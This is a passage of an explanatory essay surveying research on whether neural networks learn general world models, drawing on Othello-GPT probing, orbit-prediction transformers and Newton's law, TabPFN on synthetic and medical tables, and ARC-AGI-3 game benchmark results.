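To study how Othello-GPT processes illegal moves, Cao and colleagues inserted three kinds into the games it was given: moves to an occupied square, moves that trapped no discs, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the model's activations could accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify the kind of violation.

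They also built a detector that needs no labeled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's activations shift from one move to the next, compared with legal games at the same stage. The shifts tend to become smaller after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). It did best on moves that trapped no discs, at about 76%, and worst on moves to occupied squares, at about 60%. Applying it to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler parts, raised the overall figure to about 75%.

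These signals are correlations, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether the signals affect the network's predictions. The signals also do not show that the network has one general rule for legality, because hundreds of neurons that each check a few patterns could together produce a signal that a probe can classify as "illegal".

### What taking a network apart can prove

Researchers can prove that a network's knowledge is compact by finding a short description that reproduces its behavior, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the knowledge isn't compact, because no general method finds the shortest description, and a list of neurons may hide a pattern that is visible only at a more abstract level. The clock and pizza networks seemed to use different algorithms until McCracken and colleagues found their common template. Othello-GPT's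 heuristics might have one too, though it would also have to account for the model's mistakes.

Mistakes can therefore provide evidence that a list of neurons cannot. A chess model that fails after move 150 isn't applying the rules of chess, even if its weights have a short description. But mistakes don't show how much of the model is sound, since a network could combine a general rule with a few bad shortcuts. Giving the network a new task that depends on the same rule can help distinguish the rule from the shortcuts. Researchers used this method to find heuristics in a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately.

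## What a learned model carries over to a new task

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers could use his ellipses to predict where a planet would be, but not to explain the tides or the fall of an apple. Isaac Newton later found laws of force that apply to all three. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's laws or only a way of continuing curves. They tested this by giving the network new tasks that are easy for anyone who knows the laws.

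### The inductive bias probe

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner must favor some generalizations over others. A network that has learned the true state of an environment should favor generalizations that depend only on that state. Vafa and colleagues test for this with an *inductive bias probe*, which fine-tunes the network (trains it further) on a small new dataset. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations.

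For a board game, the researchers choose 100 lists of moves and work out which board each list leads to. They randomly label each board 0 or 1, so two lists that lead to the same board always have the same label. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these labels and record its predictions for other lists. Then they repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. A board without a label has no correct answer, so they look at which predictions agree instead of how many are right.

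Let s(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's prediction for x. The two scores are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given s(x) = s(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given s(x) ≠ s(x′) ),

averaged over the datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects states by treating equal ones alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different ones.

For example, suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line, at position 1, and on each turn steps right or stays put. Here are four inputs:

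- A: right, stay, stay (ends at 2)
- B: stay, stay, right (ends at 2)
- C: right, right, stay (ends at 3)
- D: right, stay, right (ends at 3)

The labels cover only A and D, so the learner has to guess B and C. One learner sorts the inputs by final position and another by last move.

| Labels for A and D | Sorting by position (A, B, C, D) | Sorting by last move (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
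| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The learner that sorts by position always treats A like B and C like D, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 1/2, because two positions with random labels match half the time. The learner that sorts by last move has an R-IB of 1/2 and a D-IB of 1/4. A learner that always answered 0 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

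The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so they are the same whether a network codes an Othello disc as "black" or as "mine". This choice of coding did make a large difference to linear probes.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in true positions (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it was.

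In Newton's physics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. After fine-tuning, the network made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

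F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, its predictions were poor. After fine-tuning on a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they applied the same search to a simple predictor that had the true state as input, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

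Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law. Each of the five formulas was fitted to a different thousand predictions from the same fine-tuned network. If those predictions were simply inaccurate, a search through formulas with sines and exponentials could easily return a different odd formula each time.

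A planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the network could not work out the mass from positions, and the comparison may also seem unfair for that reason. To allow for this, the researchers included two true forces from every test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In its formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), the force did weaken with distance, but the formula was still wrong.

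In a small additional test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Their estimates of the remaining values were mostly poor. All three could have recited Newton's law, so their difficulty was in recognizing where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

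Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, ran a similar experiment with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured how closely the directions of the predicted forces matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no agreement. A transformer trained only to predict positions scored 0.34. Their best variant, which predicted movement relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own internal representation of each planet would change, scored 0.54. A version trained on forces from the start scored only 0.28.

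In the same study, networks that also learned to report each planet's angular momentum made forecasts with 84% less error on average, but they predicted the direction of forces hardly any better, at 0.36. The force results come from one training run per variant and differed greatly between orbits, but they suggest that a network can forecast better without having more to carry over to a new task.

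### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to the walker on a line and to Othello. They used a transformer, two older recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that, like them, carries a running summary from step to step. After training, every network's top choice was legal more than 99% of the time in Othello and always legal on a line with five positions.

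The table gives the Othello scores. The "new" networks started from random weights and learned only from the small labeled datasets.

| Network | R-IB, new | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, new | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
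| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello made every network except the transformer better at treating equal boards alike, but it made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart.

Training raised every network's R-IB on the line with five positions. The transformer's was still the lowest, at 0.48, and the LSTM's was the highest, at 0.78. The networks did better on shorter lines.

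The Othello networks seem to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. This makes sense for networks trained to predict one move at a time. But two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so the legal moves alone don't determine the state of the game.

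One objection is that random labels make the test too strict. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, but a network that stores the board square by square, as Othello-GPT seems to, will tend to treat them alike, which lowers its D-IB. In most real tasks, treating similar boards alike would be sensible.

Results on three more natural tasks support the objection. The researchers trained networks to identify which color has more discs, whether black has more in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. The transformer that had learned Othello got 96%, 97% and 99.6% right, compared with 75%, 86% and 97% for one that hadn't. All five networks did better on all three tasks if they had learned Othello first, so they carried over something about the board.

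The objection doesn't explain the low R-IB scores, because two move sequences that produce the same board should get the same answer in any task. With 500 labels instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.85, but its R-IB fell to 0.58. The transformer may have been learning about particular move sequences instead of the boards they produce.

### A Newtonian network with a two-step memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of three problems with its design, and they change the design to fix each one.

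The 7,000 bins were the first obstacle. A transformer treats bins as separate words, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues tested the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from its representations of the bins with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared on this internal map as a blurred cloud. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances, and it needs distances to calculate gravity. Using fewer bins improved the map, and using continuous numbers instead of bins removed the need to learn a map.

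Continuous numbers caused a new problem, because small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from its own errors. The continuous version then predicted better than the version with bins.

These two changes produced accurate orbits but not Newton's physics. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Under Newton's law, two positions are enough. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to its star, M is the star's mass and Δ is a short time step, then approximately

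r(t+Δ) = 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) − Δ² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The part 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) continues the motion in a straight line, and the remaining term bends the path toward the star. A network given only two positions has to calculate this bend, which is proportional to the force, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

The networks' activations matched this reasoning. With a context of two, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The network with the long context also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

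Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune these networks on forces or any other new task. As the Othello results illustrate, reading a force from a network's activations does not show that the network would use it to answer a new question. Their simulations were also easier than the originals because every star had the same mass. If the masses had varied, a network would have needed at least three positions instead of two to compute the strength of the pull.

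### Whether people supplied the physics

These results could support the general-procedure view. The network is an ordinary transformer, nobody gave it any forces during training, and a few simple changes made it calculate them. But the results could equally support the stored-knowledge view, because the researchers chose a context of two after learning from physics that two positions are enough. The same choice wouldn't work for an Othello network, which can't work out the board from the last two moves.

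The researchers supplied very little information, since choosing one context length out of a hundred takes fewer than seven bits. But the right length is hard to identify. A procedure that tried every length and kept the best predictor would keep the long context, and so choose a model based on ellipses. Accuracy on these orbits gives no reason to prefer Newton's law to Kepler's, so the preference has to come from something else. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian model would cope better with situations unlike its training data. If so, more varied data might lead a network to Newton's law without human help, but they did not test this.

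Designers can also give a network a preference that doesn't come from physics. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look up any earlier item in its input, so it doesn't need to summarize the past. This may explain why it did worse than the recurrent networks on the line. Teoh and colleagues give the transformer a second training goal. A small additional network must predict the next summary, h(t+1), from the current summary, h(t), and the next item, x(t+1). They prove that if the transformer meets both goals perfectly, h(t) contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. The proof works because one can get the probabilities of the next item from h(t), use that item to update the summary, and repeat these steps to the end of the sequence.

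The method works on any kind of sequence, and Teoh and colleagues report gains in world modeling, reasoning, planning and language. It could therefore be part of a general procedure, but it would not necessarily lead a network to Newton's law. If the star's mass is known, a planet's elliptical path, together with the planet's place and direction of travel on it, contains the same information as the planet's position and velocity. Either description is enough to predict the orbit.

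People can supply knowledge after training too. Christou and colleagues trained their networks on systems with one planet, then added a second planet that had no effect on the first. For one type of network, the error in predicting the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04, about the same as predicting that the planet would not move. The researchers knew that the simulated planets did not pull on one another, which the network had not learned, so they solved the problem by running the network separately on each planet and its star.

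### One board for two games

Chawla and colleagues found more sharing when they trained networks on two games at once. Three of the four networks learned from 20 million games of standard Othello and 20 million of a variant, and the fourth learned from two variants. In the first variant, only the two discs at the ends of a captured line change color. In the second, which the chess master and the quick learner faced, players remove captured pieces. The third, Iago, has Othello's rules but scrambled names for the squares.

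The networks represented the board in much the same way for both games. Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe on one game and used it to edit the network's representation of the board during the other. The network's predictions changed almost as reliably as with a probe trained on the game being played.

In the network that learned Othello and Iago, the directions representing each square in the two games at first looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other at each layer, the similarity was 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions can partly align even unrelated directions, so the baseline for comparison is 0.68, the similarity that the same procedure gave for random directions.

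They also tried a single rotation for the whole network. When they gave the network a standard game and applied this rotation to its activations at any one layer except the last, it predicted the correct moves under Iago's scrambled names almost perfectly.

The same moves can lead to different boards under different rules. In the network that learned both Othello and the variant with fewer flips, the codes for a square differed most between the games where the two boards were most likely to disagree. A few components in the middle layers seem to determine which rules the network applies. Before any move had revealed which game it was, the network assigned some probability to moves that were legal in only one of the two games, and 48% of that probability went to moves legal in standard Othello. Adjusting these components could raise that share to 68% or reduce it to 1%.

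This suggests that a network can store once what two environments have in common, instead of building a separate model of each. But the network learned both games together from the start, so gradient descent could fit one board representation to both. The researchers also trained each network only once and did not test whether a trained network learns another game faster than an untrained one.

### Three grades of carry-over

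The experiments on the two-game networks and the orbit network seem to support opposite conclusions because they measured different things. A network has a *shared representation* if it uses one internal code for two environments. It shows *reuse* if it applies what it has learned about an environment to a new task in the same environment. It shows *faster learning* if it needs less experience to model a new environment.

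In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) found that a network can have a shared representation without reusing it. They trained networks on Othello games written in two "languages", each with its own names for the moves. A probe trained on one language read only 53% of the squares correctly in the other. When four moves had the same name in both languages, the figure rose to 97%. The 53% does not contradict the results from Iago, because Hua and colleagues tested whether a network represented the board the same way in both languages, not whether a rotation could make the two representations match.

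Hua and colleagues then tested whether learning in one language helped in the other. They trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, so the networks had more to learn about other openings, then fine-tuned them on varied games in one language. The networks improved in that language but got worse in the other, even when they represented the board the same way for both. The improvement did carry over when the networks read both languages but gave all their answers in a third. When each language had its own answers, the networks may have learned a separate way to turn a board into a move for each. Fine-tuning on one language may also have impaired how they produced answers in the other.

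In the other experiments on reuse, Othello networks did well at counting discs, but orbit networks did badly at calculating forces. This is probably because a network needs information about the discs to predict moves, but can predict an orbit by following an ellipse, without calculating forces. If so, a network can reuse what it had to learn for its original task, but not necessarily everything that follows from the laws of its environment.

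Only faster learning would be direct evidence of a general modeling procedure, and none of these experiments measured it in an unfamiliar domain. A simple measure would be

speedup = n(new) / n(trained),

where n(new) is the number of games a new network needs to reach a given error rate, and n(trained) is the number needed by a network that has already learned something else. A speedup above 1 on another variant of Othello might only reflect stored facts about boards and flips, so the test needs a game that has little in common with Othello.

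*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) tested networks on variants of the games they had learned to play, without further training. When the shape of the board or the way to win changed, the networks won a significant share of games in only some cases. Their knowledge often didn't fit the changed game, but the test didn't measure how quickly they could have adapted. Yuan and Søgaard came closer to testing transfer across unrelated domains. They found that learning language first usually made models worse at Othello, which suggests a speedup below 1.

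## Learning an unfamiliar world from its data alone

Researchers can test whether a network has learned a general modeling procedure by training it on many different artificial worlds, freezing its weights, and giving it data from a world outside that set. The network can then learn about the new world only from the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning.

### Two kinds of coin

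Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. Coin A lands heads 75% of the time, and coin B 25%. A network trains on 16 million sequences of flips, each from a single coin, but its input never shows which kind of coin produced a sequence.

About 6 million of the 8 million sequences from coin A begin with heads, as do about 2 million of those from coin B. The second flip is also heads in 4.5 million of the first group and 0.5 million of the second, or 5 million of the 8 million sequences that begin with heads. Training pushes the network toward answering 5/8 after seeing one head, because that answer gives the lowest average error.

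Bayes' rule gives the same number. One head makes coin A three times as likely as coin B, so the probability of another is

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

Nobody programmed the network to apply Bayes' rule. It only had to match the frequencies in its training data, and those frequencies already combine all the possible worlds in the right proportions. In general, the best prediction is

P(next | data) = Σ P(world | data) × P(next | data, world),

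where the sum runs over every world in the training mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, cite an earlier proof that a fully trained network behaves in this way.

The mixture of coins in training limits what the network can learn afterwards. Given a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, a network that has learned the ideal rule for two coins will never put the chance of heads above 3/4, however many flips it sees. If the factory had instead made coins of every possible bias in equal numbers, the best prediction after h heads in n flips would be (h + 1)/(n + 2). After 18 heads in a row, this gives 19/20, or 95%. This short rule works for coins of any bias and contains no facts about particular coins.

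But even this rule fails on a machine that alternates heads and tails. After four of each, it gives heads a probability of one half, as it would for a fair coin. A network needs training worlds in which the order of events matters to learn to notice the alternation. A network meant to predict any world therefore needs an extremely broad mixture of training worlds.

### Random programs

Solomonoff's predictor uses the broadest mixture anyone has described, which covers every program. Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated it by writing random programs in a language with seven instructions, running each for up to 1,000 steps, and training networks to predict the output. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers also adjusted how they sampled programs, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor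 of 137.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, so the researchers calculated a loose upper limit on its error from the lengths of the programs that had produced the sequences. All the networks had lower error than this limit, and bigger networks did better than smaller ones. The networks' errors grew with the length of the program.

Simpler data allowed a stricter comparison, because an exact Bayesian method exists for it. The data are sequences of 0s and 1s in which the chance of a 1 depends on the last few symbols, and the number of symbols that matter varies. The largest transformer matched the exact method almost perfectly on 6,000 new sequences. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a Bayesian predictor, at least for a narrow class of worlds.

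The evidence of transfer is weaker. When the researchers tested the networks trained on random programs on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or doing arithmetic, the transformers' accuracy improved slightly. Transformers trained directly on the simple sequences or the algorithmic tasks failed on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Like the chess models that broke down after move 150, they had learned something tied to position in the sequence.

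### Random networks

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used a different source of artificial data and tested the trained model on real text. Bloem fed random characters through recurrent networks with random weights, then fed some of the output through further random networks. The resulting text looks like gibberish, but parts of it can be predicted from other parts. Bloem trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long.

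Most regularities in these sequences are useless elsewhere. One random network might produce many semicolons and the next none. But a character that is common near the start of a sequence is usually common near the end, and this is also true of German prose and computer code. Training on millions of different sources should cancel out the regularities specific to one source and strengthen those that most sources share.

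Without any further training, the transformer predicted text from Wikipedia, a German book, and two collections of code. Bloem compared it with a Markov model, which estimates the next character by counting what followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. The transformer did substantially better on all the real data, even though Bloem chose the Markov model's best settings for each collection. It did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial test data, including some very easy patterns. In one of these, six random bits are followed by the same six bits in reverse order, over and over. The transformer did not solve this one, though a person would soon spot the pattern.

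Bloem then trained the network further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. Both became about equally accurate, but the pretrained network needed about a million fewer examples of the new data. Unlike learning language before Othello, this pretraining gave a speedup above 1, even though the network had no facts about the new domain. The saving is much smaller than the 20 million artificial sequences used for pretraining, so pretraining reduces the total amount of training only if many later tasks start from the same pretrained network.

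### Invented tables and real patients

The method has had its greatest practical success with tables. A hospital might have a table with a row for each patient, columns for age, blood pressure and so on, and a last column recording whether the patient recovered. The task is to fill in the last column for new patients. For decades the standard tool was gradient-boosted trees, which fits many small decision trees to each table separately.

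TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a transformer trained on a vast number of tables, all of them synthetic. Each table comes from a random causal model, in which some columns influence others through random formulas. Given a real table in which some rows have known answers, the trained network predicts the missing ones without changing its weights.

The original version could handle about 1,000 rows, and the one in *Nature* could handle 10,000. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the *Nature* version was the first network of its kind to outperform carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. TabPFN-3 accepts up to a million rows. The latest version, *TabPFN-3.5*, appeared in September 2026. Researchers have used versions of TabPFN to help diagnose strokes and predict antibiotic levels in the blood, as *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes. In November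 2026, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* used versions 3 and 3.5 to predict properties of materials such as explosives. Both took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

TabPFN's lead depends on the dataset. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, are for medical data and come from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026).

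| Data | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 | +0.014 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 | +0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 | +0.007 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.792 | 0.819 | −0.027 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.759 | 0.792 | −0.033 |

TabPFN-3 is slightly ahead on the three small tables, though by less than the variation between runs, and clearly behind on the two much larger intensive-care databases. This is roughly what one would expect of a good general procedure. Much depends on the assumptions a method starts with when it has only a few hundred patients to learn from. If there are many thousands, a method fitted to that table alone can find regularities that a general one misses.

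The same study simplified half of the network's 24 layers and found that its scores hardly changed, with the diabetes score falling from 0.842 to 0.841. The procedure TabPFN applies to these tables may therefore need few steps.

### What the artificial data supply

One objection is that these networks do have knowledge of the real world, because people chose the artificial data. TabPFN's developers designed its artificial tables to resemble real ones. They trained later versions on tables with missing values and outliers because real tables have them. Another version, Real-TabPFN, is trained further on real tables, which would make little sense if the artificial ones already contained everything useful.

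The coin example shows how much such a choice can be worth. Suppose a world makes up a fraction w of the training mixture. An ideal Bayesian predictor gives any sequence at least w times the probability that this world gives it. Compared with a predictor that knew the right world from the start, its total loss is therefore at most

log₂(1/w) bits.

If the world makes up a millionth of the mixture, the limit is about 20 bits, however long the sequence. Making that world a thousand times more common would lower the limit by only 10 bits. A poor choice of mixture therefore matters little when there is plenty of data, but a lot for a table of fifty patients. There is no such limit for a world that the mixture leaves out.

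Real networks fall short of this ideal, since they may never learn to recognize a world that appears only once in a million examples. Bloem also found that random recurrent networks produced more useful training data than random programs, perhaps because the networks' built-in biases suit natural language better. Grau-Moya and colleagues similarly concede that random programs may not match the tasks people care about, whereas books and websites do because people wrote them.

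No neutral choice would avoid the problem either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's predictor can keep its optimality guarantees.

People did supply TabPFN's useful inductive bias, as the objection says. But that bias isn't domain knowledge, because the same weights work for both strokes and explosives, and the synthetic tables it was trained on contain no facts about either. TabPFN is the clearest case so far of a learned modeling procedure that works across subjects. It works only on worlds that fit in a table with a column to predict, so it can't explore a maze or read a rulebook.

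### Words on a grid

Language models are trained on text rather than artificial worlds, but their input can still contain an unfamiliar structure. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words on the points of a grid. They then took a random walk between neighboring points and listed the words along the way. The model received only this list. If "apple" is next to "bird" on the grid, the two words often appear side by side in the list, although they are unrelated in ordinary text.

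To predict the next word, a model has to set aside what the words usually mean and work out which are neighbors. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the experiment and measured how far the model's activations came to match the grid. One of its measures, in its simplest form, is

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²,

where hᵢ is the model's average activation for word i and the sum covers every pair of neighbors. E falls when neighboring words have similar codes. In general it fell as the list grew longer, and distances between the codes came to match distances on the grid. In some cases, however, the pattern appeared and then partly broke down.

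So a language model can form a map of a new structure in its input without any change to its weights. But as the title of the second study suggests, the models had trouble using their maps for other tasks. This resembles the experiments in which probes could read a board that the network did not fully rely on. Such a map may partly be a side effect of how often words occur together. The map would be much better evidence of a modeling procedure if the model could use it to plan a route between two words it had never seen side by side.

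### Games without instructions

A harder test is to put a system in a new environment and let it act. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win.

In one game, code-named tu93, the player moves through something like a maze. A new player first has to find out which colored cells the keys move and which block the way. Guards and moving patrols then add rules about combat and timing. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on general ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

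The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. For each level, the foundation's baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the median is 40, a system that finishes in 80 actions is half as efficient. Thinking does not count as an action, so a system scores higher if it works out the rules from few observations than if it tries everything.

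Between them, members of the public could solve every game in the test, but OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48%. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March, and by November several scored close to 100%.

The table shows results for some leading models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. The scores come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

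| Model (2026) | Standard setup | With past reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels when it could keep its reasoning, and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI even after it could finish the games.

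Winning takes planning as well as modeling, so a high score does not show how much of a game's rules a system has learned. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, a test that separates planning from modeling. It follows a scheme called WorldTest, in which a system first explores a small world with no score to earn and then does tasks about that world, such as filling in something hidden or noticing that a rule has changed. People did better than the models in the original tests, but those models were much weaker than the ones that later mastered ARC-AGI-3.

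### Computation, memory and practice

The sudden rise in scores could have come from a better modeling procedure, more computation, or practice on similar games.

More computation during the test explains little of the gain from letting GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning. When it could do so, it scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort and 98.6% at the highest. The highest setting was also cheaper, at about $17,000 for the whole test compared with $23,000. In the standard setup, where the model loses its reasoning after every move, raising the effort from "low" to "max" increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%, again at a lower cost. The model has to work out the game again on each move in that setup, so more reasoning partly makes up for what was lost.

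Memory had a large effect on scores. OpenAI found that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard setup and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, while producing a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain came from a better procedure for building on what the model had already worked out, not from extra knowledge of games. However, people supplied that procedure from outside the model.

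The difference between models, however, must come mostly from training rather than memory. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether it included similar games.

The suspicion has a precedent in the earlier versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use static puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden rule. The foundation believes that AI companies, whether deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles, check the model's solutions automatically, and train on the correct ones. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3, the number the test assigns to it, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the number code or named the test.

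The newest scores suggest that skill at these puzzles can be narrow. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If the two models had the same general skill at finding rules, their ARC-AGI-3 scores should be closer. However, ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and planning, and differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

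ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make practice less useful. Its designers keep the games used for official scores private and make them unlike the public ones. They also check that the games differ from each other, using a test based on description length. For example, if the shortest programs they can write to solve two games have 10,000 characters each, but a single program of that length or shorter can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This check can't compare the games with what a company has used in training.

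### Writing the rules down

The models' behavior during a game is better evidence of a general procedure than their scores are. GPT-6 Astra recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned, in a compact notation it invented as it went along. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. For tu93, it began with a program for finding its way through a maze, then added one for combat and another for patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

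Other developers have built this method into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes an agent called Retrodict, which, before making another move, must show that a proposed rule fits everything it has seen so far. Another agent, Tycho, can have a program written to simulate the game, try to prove the program wrong, and use it to plan. Tycho scored 100% on the public games.

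One short procedure works for every game in the test: guessing a rule, testing it against the record and planning with it. The quick learner approached the unfamiliar board game the same way. But a system needs plausible rules to test, and GPT-6 Astra could draw on the vast amount it had read about mazes, patrols and search algorithms. The designers' ban on copying existing games doesn't remove that knowledge.

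The procedure can solve some problems with very little stored knowledge. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that has no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, aided by a few hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing time each, and a related version recovered differential equations from noisy data. CompressARC, which uses a neural network but trains it only on the puzzle at hand, solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2 and 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

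A little relevant practice helps a good deal. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Vakde notes that every concept in those test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. These results show that a small model trained only on puzzles can solve some it has never seen, and that the systems that solve nearly all of them have learned a great deal beforehand. They don't measure exactly what knowledge adds, because the sets of puzzles and the amounts of computation differ.

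## How much language models store, and whether it can be separated from reasoning

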